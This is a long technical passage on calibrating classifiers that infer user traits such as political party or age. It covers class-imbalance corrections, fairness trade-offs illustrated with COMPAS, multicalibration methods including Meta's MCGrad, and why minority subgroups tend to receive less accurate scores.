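Machine-learning researchers call the rarer outcome the minority class, and many consider its rarity a problem to fix during training. Wallace and Dahabreh (2012), in *Class Probability Estimates are Unreliable for Imbalanced Data*, reported that trained classifiers systematically underestimate the probabilities of minority-class cases, "despite ostensibly good overall calibration". To correct this, they drew many balanced samples from the data, calibrated a model on each and averaged the results. They found that this greatly improved performance on minority cases with little effect on overall calibration.

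If "minority-class cases" means people who truly belong to the rare class, calibrated scores will always show this underestimation. The 100 members in the example have an average score of 0.26, although all of them are members, and no score in the example is wrong. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, make this objection to the journal version of Wallace and Dahabreh's work. Wallace and Dahabreh judged the probabilities there partly by the Brier score within the minority class, where a lower value means only that the scores are closer to 1. A classifier that gave all 1,000 users a score of 1 would have a perfect Brier score among members.

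A classifier can underestimate a rare group by giving scores below the observed frequencies. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues found no sign of this in simulations of logistic regression, even when only 1% of cases had the outcome. Models trained on the unbalanced data had almost no average bias.

Rebalancing the training data biases the scores upward. If a developer trains on equal numbers of members and non-members when members are 10% of users, the odds of every score rise ninefold, by the same rule that applies to balanced test samples. In the example, the scores of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.6 become about 0.32, 0.69 and 0.93. The members' average score rises from 0.26 to 0.62, and the Brier score among them improves from 0.60 to 0.21. But the scores now add up to 408, although there are only 100 members, and the Brier score for all users worsens from 0.07 to 0.17.

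The rebalanced classifier labels 200 users as members at the usual threshold of 0.5. The developer could have labeled the same 200 users by keeping the original scores and lowering the threshold to 0.1, so rebalancing has miscalibrated the scores without improving the labels.

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues found much the same thing in real data. They trained models to predict ovarian cancer in 3,369 patients with tumours, about 20% of them malignant. They compared ordinary training with three ways of balancing the data: discarding majority cases, duplicating minority cases, and SMOTE, which creates artificial minority cases by interpolating between real ones. Discrimination was about the same across all four methods. The rebalanced models overstated the odds of cancer by a factor of about 4, close to what the odds rule predicts for data this unbalanced. At a threshold of 0.5, the ordinary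 models detected only about 30% of the cancers. Rebalancing raised this to around 70%, but so did lowering the ordinary models' threshold to the base rate.

In *Tipping the Balance* (2026), Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues repeated the comparison on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, using several types of model. None of the three methods improved discrimination, and all tended to worsen the Brier score.

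The damage varies a lot between models and methods, though. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) tested ensembles of decision trees on five public datasets. Their average ECE was 0.052 with ordinary training, 0.061 with SMOTE and 0.186 when Liu discarded cases from the majority class. On the most unbalanced dataset, discarding cases raised the ECE from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this to the tiny training set that remained, about 50 cases, because a control model trained on a sample of that size did equally badly. But the control sample was balanced too, so the experiment can't separate the effects of losing data and changing the base rate.

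Developers can usually repair the scores afterwards. Fitting a simple correction on separate data reduced the ECE of Liu's SMOTE models to 0.021, lower than with ordinary training, but it also removed SMOTE's small advantage in discrimination. According to Liu, applying the odds rule in reverse is less reliable for SMOTE because interpolation changes what minority cases look like as well as how many there are. Andersen and colleagues cite simulations by Carriero and others in which correction didn't always remove the error. Rebalancing and then correcting seems to add a lot of work for little or no gain.

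These tests used medical and other tabular data, so the harm to calibration could be larger or smaller for classifiers that read a user's posts, but the change in base rate would still need correcting. Developers could easily miss the problem because researchers in this area rarely measure calibration. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviewed 71 empirical studies and found no calibration measure in any of them.

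### When base rates differ between subgroups

Subgroup calibration is a legitimate test, but it conflicts with another natural requirement, that a classifier make mistakes equally often in every subgroup. The conflict became famous through COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to rate a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Defenders of the tool replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups, and both claims were correct.

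Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that such conflicts are nearly unavoidable. Their conditions, applied to a classifier that predicts whether users are Democrats, are as follows:

- Scores are calibrated within each subgroup.
- Democrats have the same average score in both subgroups.
- Non-Democrats have the same average score in both subgroups.

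All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or if both subgroups contain the same share of Democrats. The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Let b be the share of Democrats in a subgroup, x the average score among its Democrats and y the average score among its non-Democrats. Calibration makes the average score in the subgroup equal to b, so

b = bx + (1 − b)y, which rearranges to y = (1 − x) × b/(1 − b).

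The last two conditions require x and y to be the same in both subgroups. If b differs between the subgroups, then b/(1 − b) differs too, and the equation can hold for both only if prediction is perfect, with x = 1 and y = 0.

Here is an example with 100 users in each subgroup, 60 Democrats in A and 20 in B.

| Subgroup | Score for "Democrat" | Users | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 40 | 36 |
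| A | 0.4 | 60 | 24 |
| B | 0.6 | 20 | 12 |
| B | 0.1 | 80 | 8 |

Although the scores are calibrated within each subgroup, Democrats in B get lower scores on average than non-Democrats in A. Democrats average 0.7 in A and 0.4 in B, and non-Democrats average 0.45 in A and 0.15 in B.

The result holds however the scores are produced, including by human judges. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the conditions can hold even approximately only when prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The conflict is therefore mild when the base rates are close. For example, if Democrats made up 50% of one subgroup and 48% of the other, and their calibrated scores averaged 0.7 in both, non-Democrats' scores would average 0.30 and 0.28.

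Those conditions concern average scores, while ProPublica's complaint concerned labels. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved a related result for labels. It uses three rates:

- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the trait whom the system labels as having it.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with the trait whom it misses.
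- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of positive labels that are right.

Suppose a share b of a subgroup has the trait. The correct positive labels then make up b × (1 − FNR) of the subgroup. For each correct positive label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong ones by the share of people without the trait gives

FPR = b/(1 − b) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two subgroups have different base rates but the same PPV, they can't also have the same FPR and FNR, unless the labels are perfect or never find anyone with the trait.

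In the Florida county whose records ProPublica obtained, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. An earlier version of the paper, Chouldechova (2016), gives an FPR of 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, and an FNR of 28% and 48%, respectively. Putting these figures into the equation gives PPVs of about 62% and 59%. A high-risk label was thus about equally reliable for both races, so with such different base rates the error rates had to differ.

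Subgroup calibration and equal error rates can sometimes go together. When a developer applies a threshold to calibrated scores, the resulting labels can have different PPVs, as in the city example (90% and 60%), which leaves room for equal error rates. Chouldechova stated in an earlier version of her paper that calibrated scores must produce labels with equal PPVs, but corrected this in the 2017 version.

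In the example with subgroups A and B, the scores are calibrated in each subgroup and the error rates are equal, even though 60% of users in A are Democrats and only 20% in B. At a threshold of 0.5, the system labels 40 users in A and 20 in B as Democrats. It finds 36 of the 60 Democrats in A and 12 of the 20 in B, which is 60% in both. It mislabels 4 of the 40 non-Democrats in A and 8 of the 80 in B, which is 10% in both. However, the label "Democrat" is right for 90% of the users who get it in A and only 60% in B.

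*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) works out when calibrated scores can produce labels with equal error rates across subgroups. In each subgroup, the share of people with the trait has to be at least the threshold among users labelled positive and below it among the rest. If only 10% of subgroup B were Democrats, the same error rates would give 6 correct positive labels and 9 incorrect ones. A calibrated score for those 15 users would be 0.4, which is too low to label them Democrats at a threshold of 0.5. Better information about users makes the condition easier to meet. Reich and Vijaykumar applied their method to COMPAS and were able to equalize the error rates while keeping the scores calibrated.

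Error rates equalized this way can become unequal when the threshold changes. If the invented classifier's threshold is lowered to 0.3, it labels everyone in A a Democrat, including all 40 non-Democrats, while nothing changes in B. The method also usually has to label some people differently than the most accurate scores would.

### Choosing between the criteria

The argument for subgroup calibration is that a score should mean the same thing for everyone who gets it. If a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance in one subgroup and a 50% chance in another, anyone who uses the scores has a reason to treat people with the same score differently depending on their subgroup, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out. Calibration is also compatible with accuracy, because the best possible probabilities are calibrated in every subgroup. Equal error rates generally require giving up some accuracy, and Benger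 and Ligett give this contrast as one reason for the appeal of calibration.

Subgroup calibration on its own is weak protection against mislabeling individual users. If 60% of the users in subgroup A are Democrats, a classifier that gives every user in A a score of 0.6 is calibrated on A, but at a threshold of 0.5 it labels every non-Democrat in A a Democrat.

The argument for equal error rates is that someone who would not have reoffended has done nothing to deserve a higher score than a similar person of another race. Chouldechova considers courts that jail every defendant rated high-risk and release the rest. With the COMPAS error rates, among defendants who would not have reoffended, these courts would jail 45% of those who are Black and 23% of those who are white. She limits the argument to cases where a high score brings a penalty, since some courts use risk scores to decide who gets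 help.

Kleinberg and colleagues also give an example closer to personalization. If an advertising system expects few women to like football, a woman who wants to see a football advertisement may get a lower score than a man who wants to see it just as much. The scores can be calibrated for both sexes, and she still misses the advertisement because of other women's tastes.

A developer can equalize error rates by having the system make more mistakes in the subgroup it serves better, without helping anyone. Equal error rates can also hide differences within smaller sets of people. When Chouldechova compared only defendants who were charged with minor offences and had similar criminal records, the false positive rates of Black and white defendants still differed considerably.

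Kleinberg and colleagues recommend neither criterion over the other. For a group classifier, the choice should depend on how the guess is used. Subgroup calibration matters more if a chatbot uses the score to decide whether to ask Dana a question, or if an analyst adds up scores to estimate totals. Error rates matter more when a label takes something away from people, as ChatGPT's age prediction does when it restricts an adult. Suppose some adults mostly ask about video games, as many teenagers do. Even with calibrated age scores, the system would probably restrict these adults more often than other adults, and they could reasonably object to being restricted because of other people's ages.

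## Multicalibration across intersecting subgroups

A ChatGPT user belongs to many subgroups at once, defined by traits such as sex, home town, first language and an interest in video games. An age classifier can be calibrated for women overall and for rural users overall but badly miscalibrated for rural women.

Suppose a classifier gives 100 users a score of 0.8 for "conservative". (These figures are invented, as are any below without a named source.) Of these users, 80 belong to an ethnic majority, and 68 of them are conservative. The other 20 belong to a minority, and 12 of them are conservative. Like the party score that was wrong for Asian American users, this score is right overall, but it is 0.05 too low for the majority, 85% of whom are conservative, and 0.20 too high for the minority, 60% of whom are conservative.

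Checking the majority and the minority separately would reveal that error. Separate checks can still miss errors like those in the table below, where 200 users all score 0.7 and each cell shows how many of its users are conservative.

| | Urban | Rural | Both regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 70 of 100 |
| 40 and over | 30 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 70 of 100 |
| Both ages | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 140 of 200 |

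The score is exactly right for each age group and each region but wrong by 0.10 for every combination of the two. O'Neill and Costello (2026), in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, credit Kearns and colleagues with the usual name for this weakness, "fairness gerrymandering".

### Why one correction for everyone fails

Developers usually repair miscalibrated scores with a recalibration method, which uses labelled users outside the training data to fit a rule that replaces each score with a better one. Temperature scaling converts a score to log odds and divides the result by a fitted constant. With a constant of 2, a score of 0.8 becomes 0.67 because its odds fall from 4 to 2. Platt scaling multiplies the log odds by one fitted constant and adds another. Isotonic regression replaces scores with observed frequencies, merging neighbouring scores as a CORP diagram does.

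All these rules use only the score. The 100 users in the first example have the same score, so they would all get the same new one. A new score of 0.6 would be right for the minority but 0.25 too low for the majority. The best compromise, 0.725, is wrong by 0.125 for both. In practice these rules would leave the score at 0.8, because 0.8 is right for the 100 users as a whole. Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport (2025), in *Clustered Calibration*, make the same criticism of methods that sort users into bins by score, since the score alone doesn't show which subpopulation a user comes from.

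Fitting one rule for the majority and another for the minority would fix the first example but not the second, where there is no error to correct within any single age group or region. To fix the second, the developer has to include combinations of attributes, and then a user falls under several rules at once.

### The definition

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced multicalibration to handle this. The developer chooses a collection of subgroups, which can overlap, and a tolerance α. In the notation used above for calibration, a classifier f is α-multicalibrated on the collection if

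|P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p, user in S) − p| ≤ α

for every subgroup S in the collection and every score p, leaving out at most a fraction α of the users in each subgroup. The exemption covers scores that only a handful of people receive. With a tolerance of 0.05, the first example fails if the collection includes the minority, and the second fails if it includes any of the four combinations.

The collection can't include every possible set of users because then only a perfect classifier would pass, as Hu's objection implies. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine an auditor who finds, once the outcomes are known, a set of people who did better than predicted. Either the classifier overlooked something about them or they were lucky. The researchers therefore count only sets that a simple rule could have picked out beforehand from the users' data, such as those defined by a combination of up to four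 attributes or by a small decision tree.

This makes multicalibration stronger than ordinary subgroup calibration. The flat score of 0.6 for "Democrat" was calibrated on subgroup A. Suppose half of A belong to a trade union, and 90% of the union members are Democrats compared with 30% of the rest. If the collection includes "union members in A", the flat score fails multicalibration because it is off by 0.30 for those members.

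Multiaccuracy is a weaker requirement than multicalibration. It requires only that the mean score in each subgroup be within α of the share who belong to the predicted group. The difference between the two is the subgroup's signed error. Suppose 50 rural users score 0.9 and another 50 score 0.5, and 35 of each 50 are conservative. The mean score is 0.7 and 70 of the 100 are conservative, so the classifier is perfectly multiaccurate for rural users, even though both scores are off by 0.20. Multiaccuracy is enough for an analyst who adds up scores to estimate how many rural users are conservative, but not for a chatbot that adapts when the score reaches 0.9.

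### Finding the errors and correcting them

The original algorithm can start from any classifier's scores. It works on a set of labelled users, as follows:

1. Sort the scores into levels, such as tenths.
2. In each subgroup, at each level with enough users, compare the mean score with the share who belong to the predicted group.
3. Where the two differ by more than the tolerance, shift the scores of those users by the difference.
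4. Repeat until no difference exceeds the tolerance.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' method corrects errors in the order it finds them. The greedy version described in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) always corrects the worst error first, measured by the squared error times the share of users affected.

In the table of ages and regions, suppose the collection contains the two age groups, the two regions and one combination, urban users under 40. At the start, that combination is the only subgroup in the collection with an error. 80% of its users are conservative, so the algorithm raises those 50 scores to 0.8. The only under-40s still at 0.7 are now the rural ones, of whom 60% are conservative. The "under 40" subgroup therefore has an error at 0.7, and the algorithm lowers those scores to 0.6. It also lowers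 the scores of the urban users still at 0.7, who are all 40 or over, to 0.6. Only the 50 rural users aged 40 and over are left at 0.7, and the algorithm raises their scores to 0.8.

Four shifts correct all four cells, although the collection includes only one of those cells. The numbers in this example are unusually convenient. A shift for one subgroup can make scores wrong that were right in another, so the algorithm has to keep rechecking.

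The shifts must eventually end because each one lowers the squared error, as in Roth and colleagues' procedure for reconciling two classifiers. Suppose some users all have score s, and a share m of them are members. Moving their scores to m lowers their Brier score by (s − m)². If they make up a fraction w of all users, the overall Brier score falls by w(s − m)². The first shift above lowers it by 0.25 × 0.1² = 0.0025, and the four shifts together lower it from 0.21 to 0.20.

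Suppose the algorithm corrects only errors above 0.05 that affect at least 1% of users. Each shift then lowers the squared error by at least 0.01 × 0.05² = 0.000025. The squared error starts at 0.21 and can't fall below zero, so the algorithm can make at most 8,400 shifts.

The argument also means that multicalibration doesn't have to reduce accuracy. It does make the classifier more complicated, as *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) points out. The developer has to keep every shift along with the original classifier. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes saving the shifts as a list and applying them one at a time to new users. The order matters because "under 40 with a score of 0.7" describes different people before and after the first shift.

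According to *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026), a useful correction is also hard to design partly because the scores must be rounded into levels again at every step. Users at 0.71 and 0.79 may land in the same level and get the same final score, even if there were good reasons for their different original scores.

The error is also guaranteed to fall only for the users whose labels the algorithm has seen. The algorithm searches those labels for the largest errors, and some of these will be due to chance. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reduce this overfitting with a technique from privacy research. The algorithm submits its current average prediction for a set of users and receives the observed average, with some noise added, only if the two are far apart. It therefore gets less information from the sample and is less likely to fit chance patterns in it.

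### How many users it takes

A developer who wants to cover every combination of attributes soon has too few people in each one. Attributes with 2, 2, 4, 5 and 6 possible values make 480 full combinations. If 10,000 test users were spread evenly, each combination would have about 21 users, or about 2 at each of ten score levels.

With so few users in each cell, chance alone can produce large apparent errors. Suppose every user scores 0.8 and that score is correct in all 480 cells. About two cells would still contain 11 or fewer conservatives out of 21, an apparent error of more than 0.27. An algorithm that corrects the largest errors first would start by changing the scores in those two cells, even though they were already correct. Measuring a rate near 80% to within 0.05 takes about 256 users, so 480 cells would take roughly 123,000 users for one score level and more than a million for ten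 levels.

Real users aren't spread evenly across subgroups either. O'Neill and Costello grouped the people in Adult, a standard dataset drawn from the US census, into cells whose members had identical values on every recorded variable. They found 37% of non-white people in cells of 25 or fewer, compared with 9% of white people. A quarter of non-white people were in cells of at least 100, compared with three quarters of white people.

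Still, a developer doesn't need a separate sample for each subgroup, because one user counts towards every subgroup she belongs to. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that, leaving out constants and minor terms, it is enough for the number of labelled users to grow in proportion to

log(number of subgroups) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5),

where γ is the smallest subgroup's share of the population. Going from 480 subgroups to 960 of the same size raises this by only about 11%. Halving the smallest share multiplies it by 2.8, and halving the tolerance multiplies it by 45. For multiaccuracy the denominator is α² × γ, so halving the tolerance multiplies the requirement by 4. These formulas give a number of users that is sufficient, and fewer may do. They suggest that a developer can afford a long list of subgroups but not very small ones or a very tight tolerance.

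Computing time is a bigger constraint, because the basic algorithm checks every subgroup in turn. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove that any general shortcut would require solving a learning problem that computer scientists consider very hard.

A service often has labels for only some of its users. Some may have declared themselves conservative while many others have declared nothing, leaving no confirmed non-conservatives. Futami and Ishida show that one can still measure multicalibration error from such data if the overall share of conservatives is known. Suppose that share is 40%, and rural users who score 0.7 make up 7% of the declared conservatives and 5% of all users. Conservatives among these rural users are then 0.4 × 7% = 2.8% of all users. The true rate of conservatives among them is 2.8/5 = 56%, so their score is 0.14 too high.

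The estimate is sensitive to the 40% figure. If the true share were 50%, the same data would give 0.5 × 7% = 3.5%, and the score would be exactly right. The method also assumes that people who declare their politics are typical of all conservatives, which seems doubtful. In Futami and Ishida's experiments, estimates from such partial labels could track those from full labels, and corrections fitted to the partial labels could improve calibration. Their framework also covers having no labelled users, if there are two populations with known, different shares of conservatives.

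### When the correction helps

In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test of whether multicalibration is worth the extra effort. They used five tabular, two text and two image datasets, each with between 10 and 20 overlapping subgroups. In more than 45,000 runs, they compared ordinary training, standard recalibration and two families of multicalibration algorithms, including Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' original. Their main measure was the smooth ECE of the worst-calibrated subgroup.

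The results for MEPS, a dataset of about 10,000 people from a US medical survey, show the pattern for tabular data:

| Model | No correction | Isotonic regression | Original multicalibration algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.104 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.097 | 0.104 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.186 | 0.104 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.218 | 0.104 |
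| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 |

The correction greatly improved the three models with bad scores but did not help the three with good ones. The neural network scored 0.076 with the newer family of algorithms, but that change is within the noise. Some of the error in the better models is probably due to chance, since small subgroups tend to look miscalibrated and this measure is based on the worst of them.

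The last column contains the same figure six times, presumably because Hansen and colleagues let the share of data reserved for the correction vary up to 100%, and the best setting left the original model nothing to train on. The algorithm would then have built its own classifier from a constant score. That classifier was right 83.5% of the time, compared with 86.4% for the uncorrected neural network. Reserving labelled users for the correction can therefore lower accuracy, even though the correction itself lowers squared error. Reusing the training data instead sometimes worked but often made the worst subgroup worse.

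On text and images, the original algorithm reduced the worst subgroup's calibration error in five of six experiments. The error fell from 0.07 to 0.02 for an image model that looked for cancer in tissue samples, and from 0.060 to 0.043 for a language model that detected toxic comments, with subgroups such as comments mentioning Muslims. But isotonic regression got the language model's error down to 0.032, and it helped in four of the six experiments. It gives the same correction to all examples with the same score, whatever their subgroup, so much of the error must have been common to all the subgroups.

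*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* is part of a line of theory that would explain why well-trained models need so little further correction. If a simple shift for some subgroup would lower a model's error, training should already have made it. Hansen and colleagues caution that the proofs assume an idealized training procedure. They recommend trying isotonic regression first, since it is fast and has no settings to tune, and then checking the worst subgroup. This advice is sensible for group classifiers too. A classifier trained on thousands of labelled users may need nothing more. Multicalibration seems more likely to help with the token probabilities of a general-purpose language model, because nobody trained them to match the frequency of party membership.

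All these tests had only two outcomes. Hansen and colleagues note that the number of users needed usually grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. A developer whose classifier covers five parties could correct each party's score separately, but would then have to rescale the scores to sum to 1, which can undo part of the correction.

### Multicalibration at Meta

*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest known deployment. The developer supplies a list of features, such as age and country, and the method finds the subgroups itself. In each round, it trains small decision trees to predict the outcome from the features and the current score. A tree that splits users by country, then age, then score in effect picks out a subgroup and a score level. The trees' corrections produce new scores, which become an input to the next round.

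After each round, the method tests the new scores on held-out users. If a round makes the scores worse, the method discards that round's changes and stops. If the first round doesn't help, it keeps the original scores. This safeguard is useful because Hansen and colleagues found the older algorithms very sensitive to their settings.

In Meta's live comparisons, MCGrad significantly outperformed Platt scaling for 24 of 27 models. On a second platform with more than 120 models, it improved the ECE for 86.0% of them and the log loss, a measure of overall accuracy like the Brier score, for 88.7%. These are Meta's own figures, averaged over all users. They are good evidence that the method is safe to run at scale, but weaker evidence that the worst-served subgroups benefited.

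Tax and colleagues measure calibration across subgroups with multicalibration error, which requires no bins. (They abbreviate it to MCE, which elsewhere usually stands for maximum calibration error.) They sort each subgroup's users by score and find the range of scores where the sum of outcomes minus scores is furthest from zero. Dividing this sum by the number of users in the subgroup gives the size of the error. Dividing that size by the standard deviation expected from a calibrated classifier gives a second ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence. The multicalibration error is the highest value of this second ratio in any subgroup.

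In the first example, the minority has 12 conservatives where the scores imply 16. The error is 4/20 = 0.20 and the standard deviation is √(0.8 × 0.2/20) = 0.089, so the ratio of error to standard deviation is 2.2. For the majority, the ratio is 0.05/0.045, or 1.1. The multicalibration error over these two subgroups is the larger ratio, 2.2.

A high ratio can come from a small error. A subgroup of 20,000 users who all score 0.8, with an error of just 0.01, would have a ratio of 3.5 and outrank the minority. The maximum ratio also rises with the number of subgroups checked. Among 480 separate subgroups, at least one ratio above 3 is likely even when every score is right. An evaluator should therefore report the error and the number of subgroups with the ratio.

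### Subgroups of answers

Researchers have also applied multicalibration to a language model's confidence in its own answers, using subgroups of answers instead of people. In 2024, Detommaso and colleagues defined these subgroups by topic. According to Fedorova and colleagues, the method corrects an initial confidence score for each topic where it is wrong, without changing the language model. Hansen and colleagues report that the standard algorithm also had problems in this setting, and that Detommaso and colleagues had to stop it early and adapt its bins.

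Fedorova and colleagues found calibration errors that cancel out within a topic. They studied answers by Qwen3-8B, a small open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Among its answers about computer security with a corrected confidence between 70% and 80%, mean confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%, so confidence appeared well calibrated. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the written reasoning included several plausible answers and 90.6% when it did not, although mean confidence was about 76% in both sets.

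They then added subgroups based on such features of the reasoning. On four question-answering benchmarks, this lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with using topics alone, while calibration within topics stayed about the same. Surprisingly, correcting with only the reasoning subgroups also improved calibration across topics.

The same could work for group classifiers. A developer could divide conversations by length, or by whether the user mentioned politics, instead of dividing users by age or race. Nobody seems to have tested this on users. Fedorova and colleagues prove that extra subgroups lower error only if they carry information about errors that the existing ones miss.

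### Who chooses the subgroups

The guarantee covers only the subgroups in the collection, so a developer could choose subgroups on which the classifier already does well. Choosing them before looking at the results is the obvious precaution. According to Tax and colleagues, a harder problem is that developers often don't know which subgroups to protect, and the list can change with the law or company policy.

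MCGrad requires features instead of predefined subgroups. Features are easier to choose, but the choice still matters. If first language isn't among them and no other feature is a proxy for it, MCGrad can't correct a calibration error specific to Spanish speakers.

Lavi and colleagues look for subgroups that nobody has named. They group users by the classifier's internal representations of them and fit a correction for each cluster. Each correction stays close to a common one unless the data justify a difference. On six tabular datasets, the method matched or improved on standard recalibration on Brier score and log loss. They acknowledge that it offers no guarantee for any particular set of people. It also depends on what the classifier already distinguishes, so rural women won't form a cluster if the classifier represents them like everyone else.

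Discovered subgroups therefore supplement named ones. Fedorova and colleagues distinguish subgroups that matter for outside reasons, such as medical questions, from those that matter only because they improve the predictions. A developer should name the first kind and can let an algorithm find the second.

### Rare subgroups and rare outcomes

Many definitions of multicalibration allow larger errors in smaller subgroups. Futami and Ishida's definition multiplies the error by the share of users affected. With a limit of 0.002, a score given to half of all users can be off by at most 0.004, but a score given to a subgroup of 1% can be off by up to 0.20. Fedorova and colleagues' definition also allows larger errors as subgroups get smaller. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues apply the same tolerance to every subgroup, but their guarantee covers only subgroups above a minimum size. Hansen and colleagues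 set that minimum at 0.5% of the data, or 50 people in a test of 10,000.

Leniency toward small subgroups is reasonable because nobody can detect a calibration error of 0.05 among 20 people. But a developer who calls a classifier "multicalibrated" tells readers little about its calibration for small minorities without also stating the smallest subgroup covered and the error allowed there.

A small subgroup can still get a cautious correction. O'Neill and Costello recommend estimates that allow for sample size, such as (K + 1)/(N + 2) when K of N people have the trait. This gives 20% for none out of 3 and 1% for none out of 100. The formula pulls the estimate towards 50%, but when a classifier already provides a score, it makes more sense to pull the estimate towards that score. If the developer gives the score of 0.8 the same weight as 50 users, the minority's 12 out of 20 gives (40 + 12)/(50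 + 20) = 0.74. This moves the score part of the way to the observed rate of 0.6, and more data would move it further.

La Cava, Lett and Wan proposed proportional multicalibration to deal with rare outcomes. An ordinary tolerance of 0.05 accepts a score of 0.55 where the true rate is 50%, but it also accepts a score of 0.10 where the true rate is 5%, even though that score is double the true rate. The proportional version limits the error as a percentage of the observed rate. This suits small preference groups, whose scores are mostly low, but it takes far more data. Measuring a rate of 50% to within a tenth of its value takes about 400 users, while measuring a rate of 5% with the same relative precision takes about 7,600.

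O'Neill and Costello tested a method for proportional multicalibration on three datasets and report that it still contradicted the evidence for a substantial proportion of subgroups. They prefer a classifier that declines to answer when the data rule out both possible labels, as when 50 of 100 identical people have the trait. Their manuscript is awaiting review, and their classifier is designed so that it always passes their consistency test. Their case for declining applies more to labels than to scores. A score of 0.5 is a good one for those 100 people, and a chatbot that receives it can ask the user about the trait.

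### Subgroups the system can't see

A system can adjust the scores of rural women only if its data identify them. A chatbot that has to guess a user's party probably lacks data on the user's race, age and region too. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues include this limit in their definition, which protects only subgroups that a rule can pick out from the available data. They also mention that special treatment based on sensitive attributes can be illegal in some contexts.

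The system could also infer the subgroup, but it would then correct the scores of users it classifies as members, whether or not they are. In the earlier example of 100 users who score 0.8, a second classifier might flag 20 as minority users and be right about 10 of them. If its mistakes are unrelated to politics, 72.5% of the flagged users are conservative, as are 82% of the others. Changing each set's scores to match these rates calibrates both sets. But half of the real minority users are in each set, so their average score is still about 0.77, while their true rate is 0.60. The correction reduces their error only from 0.20 to 0.17.

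The attribute being predicted can't define a subgroup. Among users who really are conservative, the correct score for "conservative" is always 1, so calibration within that subgroup would again require perfect prediction.

Surveying users about their other attributes is more useful than guessing those too. The developer can ask a random sample of users for their politics, age, region and ethnicity, then measure calibration within each combination of age, region and ethnicity that has enough people. The results show which subgroups have miscalibrated scores, and whether something the system can observe, such as the language of the conversation, would identify most of the people affected. The developer still can't correct scores by subgroup for users outside the sample, because their attributes remain unknown.

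## Why calibration is often worse for minority and less-represented users

Suppose 1,000 users mention going to church, and a chatbot has no other information that helps predict their politics. Of these users, 900 belong to an ethnic majority, and 80% of them are conservative. The other 100 belong to a minority, and 40% of them are conservative. (These figures are invented, as are any below without a named source.) In total, 760 users are conservative, so the chatbot gives everyone a score of 0.76. This score is 0.04 too low for the majority and 0.36 too high for the minority.

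The minority's error is nine times as large because the majority has nine times as many people. When a score is right overall, the errors in the two subgroups must cancel, and here each comes to 36 people. If the subgroups differ, the smaller one has the larger error. This can happen without any prejudice in the data, and it would affect left-handed users as readily as an ethnic minority. The error can also go the other way, so a minority more conservative than the majority would get scores that are too low.

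We therefore need to explain why a classifier would give users from different subgroups the same score when they belong to the predicted group at different rates.

### When ordinary training leaves a gap

Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, worked out when ordinary training, with no fairness rule added, gives calibrated scores within subgroups. They compare a classifier with an ideal one that knows each user's subgroup as well as all the features. For users who are alike in both respects, the ideal classifier's score is the exact share who belong to the predicted group, so it is calibrated in every subgroup. The real classifier's excess error is the difference between its average error and the ideal one's. If training minimizes squared error, as in the Brier score, then

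average calibration gap in a subgroup ≤ 2 × √(excess error / subgroup's share of users).

With an excess error of 0.001, the gap can be at most 0.067 for a subgroup with 90% of the users and 0.2 for one with 10%. The limit is looser for the smaller subgroup because its errors affect the average less. Scores that are off by 0.1 add 0.001 to the Brier score if they belong to a tenth of the users and 0.009 if they belong to the other nine tenths, so fixing the majority's error during training lowers the average error nine times as much.

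These are upper limits, and the actual gap can be smaller. In the church example, the chatbot's excess error is 0.9 × 0.04² + 0.1 × 0.36² = 0.0144, which allows a gap of up to 0.76 for the minority, but the actual gap is 0.36.

For squared error, Liu and colleagues split the excess into three amounts that add up exactly:

- error from training on a limited sample, which contains chance patterns
- error from using a model too simple to make the best use of the features
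- error from features that don't reveal the subgroup, when users with the same features belong to the predicted group at different rates in different subgroups.

Each of these corresponds to a common explanation for poor calibration among minorities, and each can be tested.

A flexible model trained on few minority examples can memorize them and then give new minority users scores that are too extreme. Liu and colleagues construct cases in which the calibration gap in the smallest subgroup shrinks only with the square root of its number of training examples, so a subgroup with a hundredth as many examples would have about ten times the gap. If memorization is the cause, collecting more minority examples should narrow the gap.

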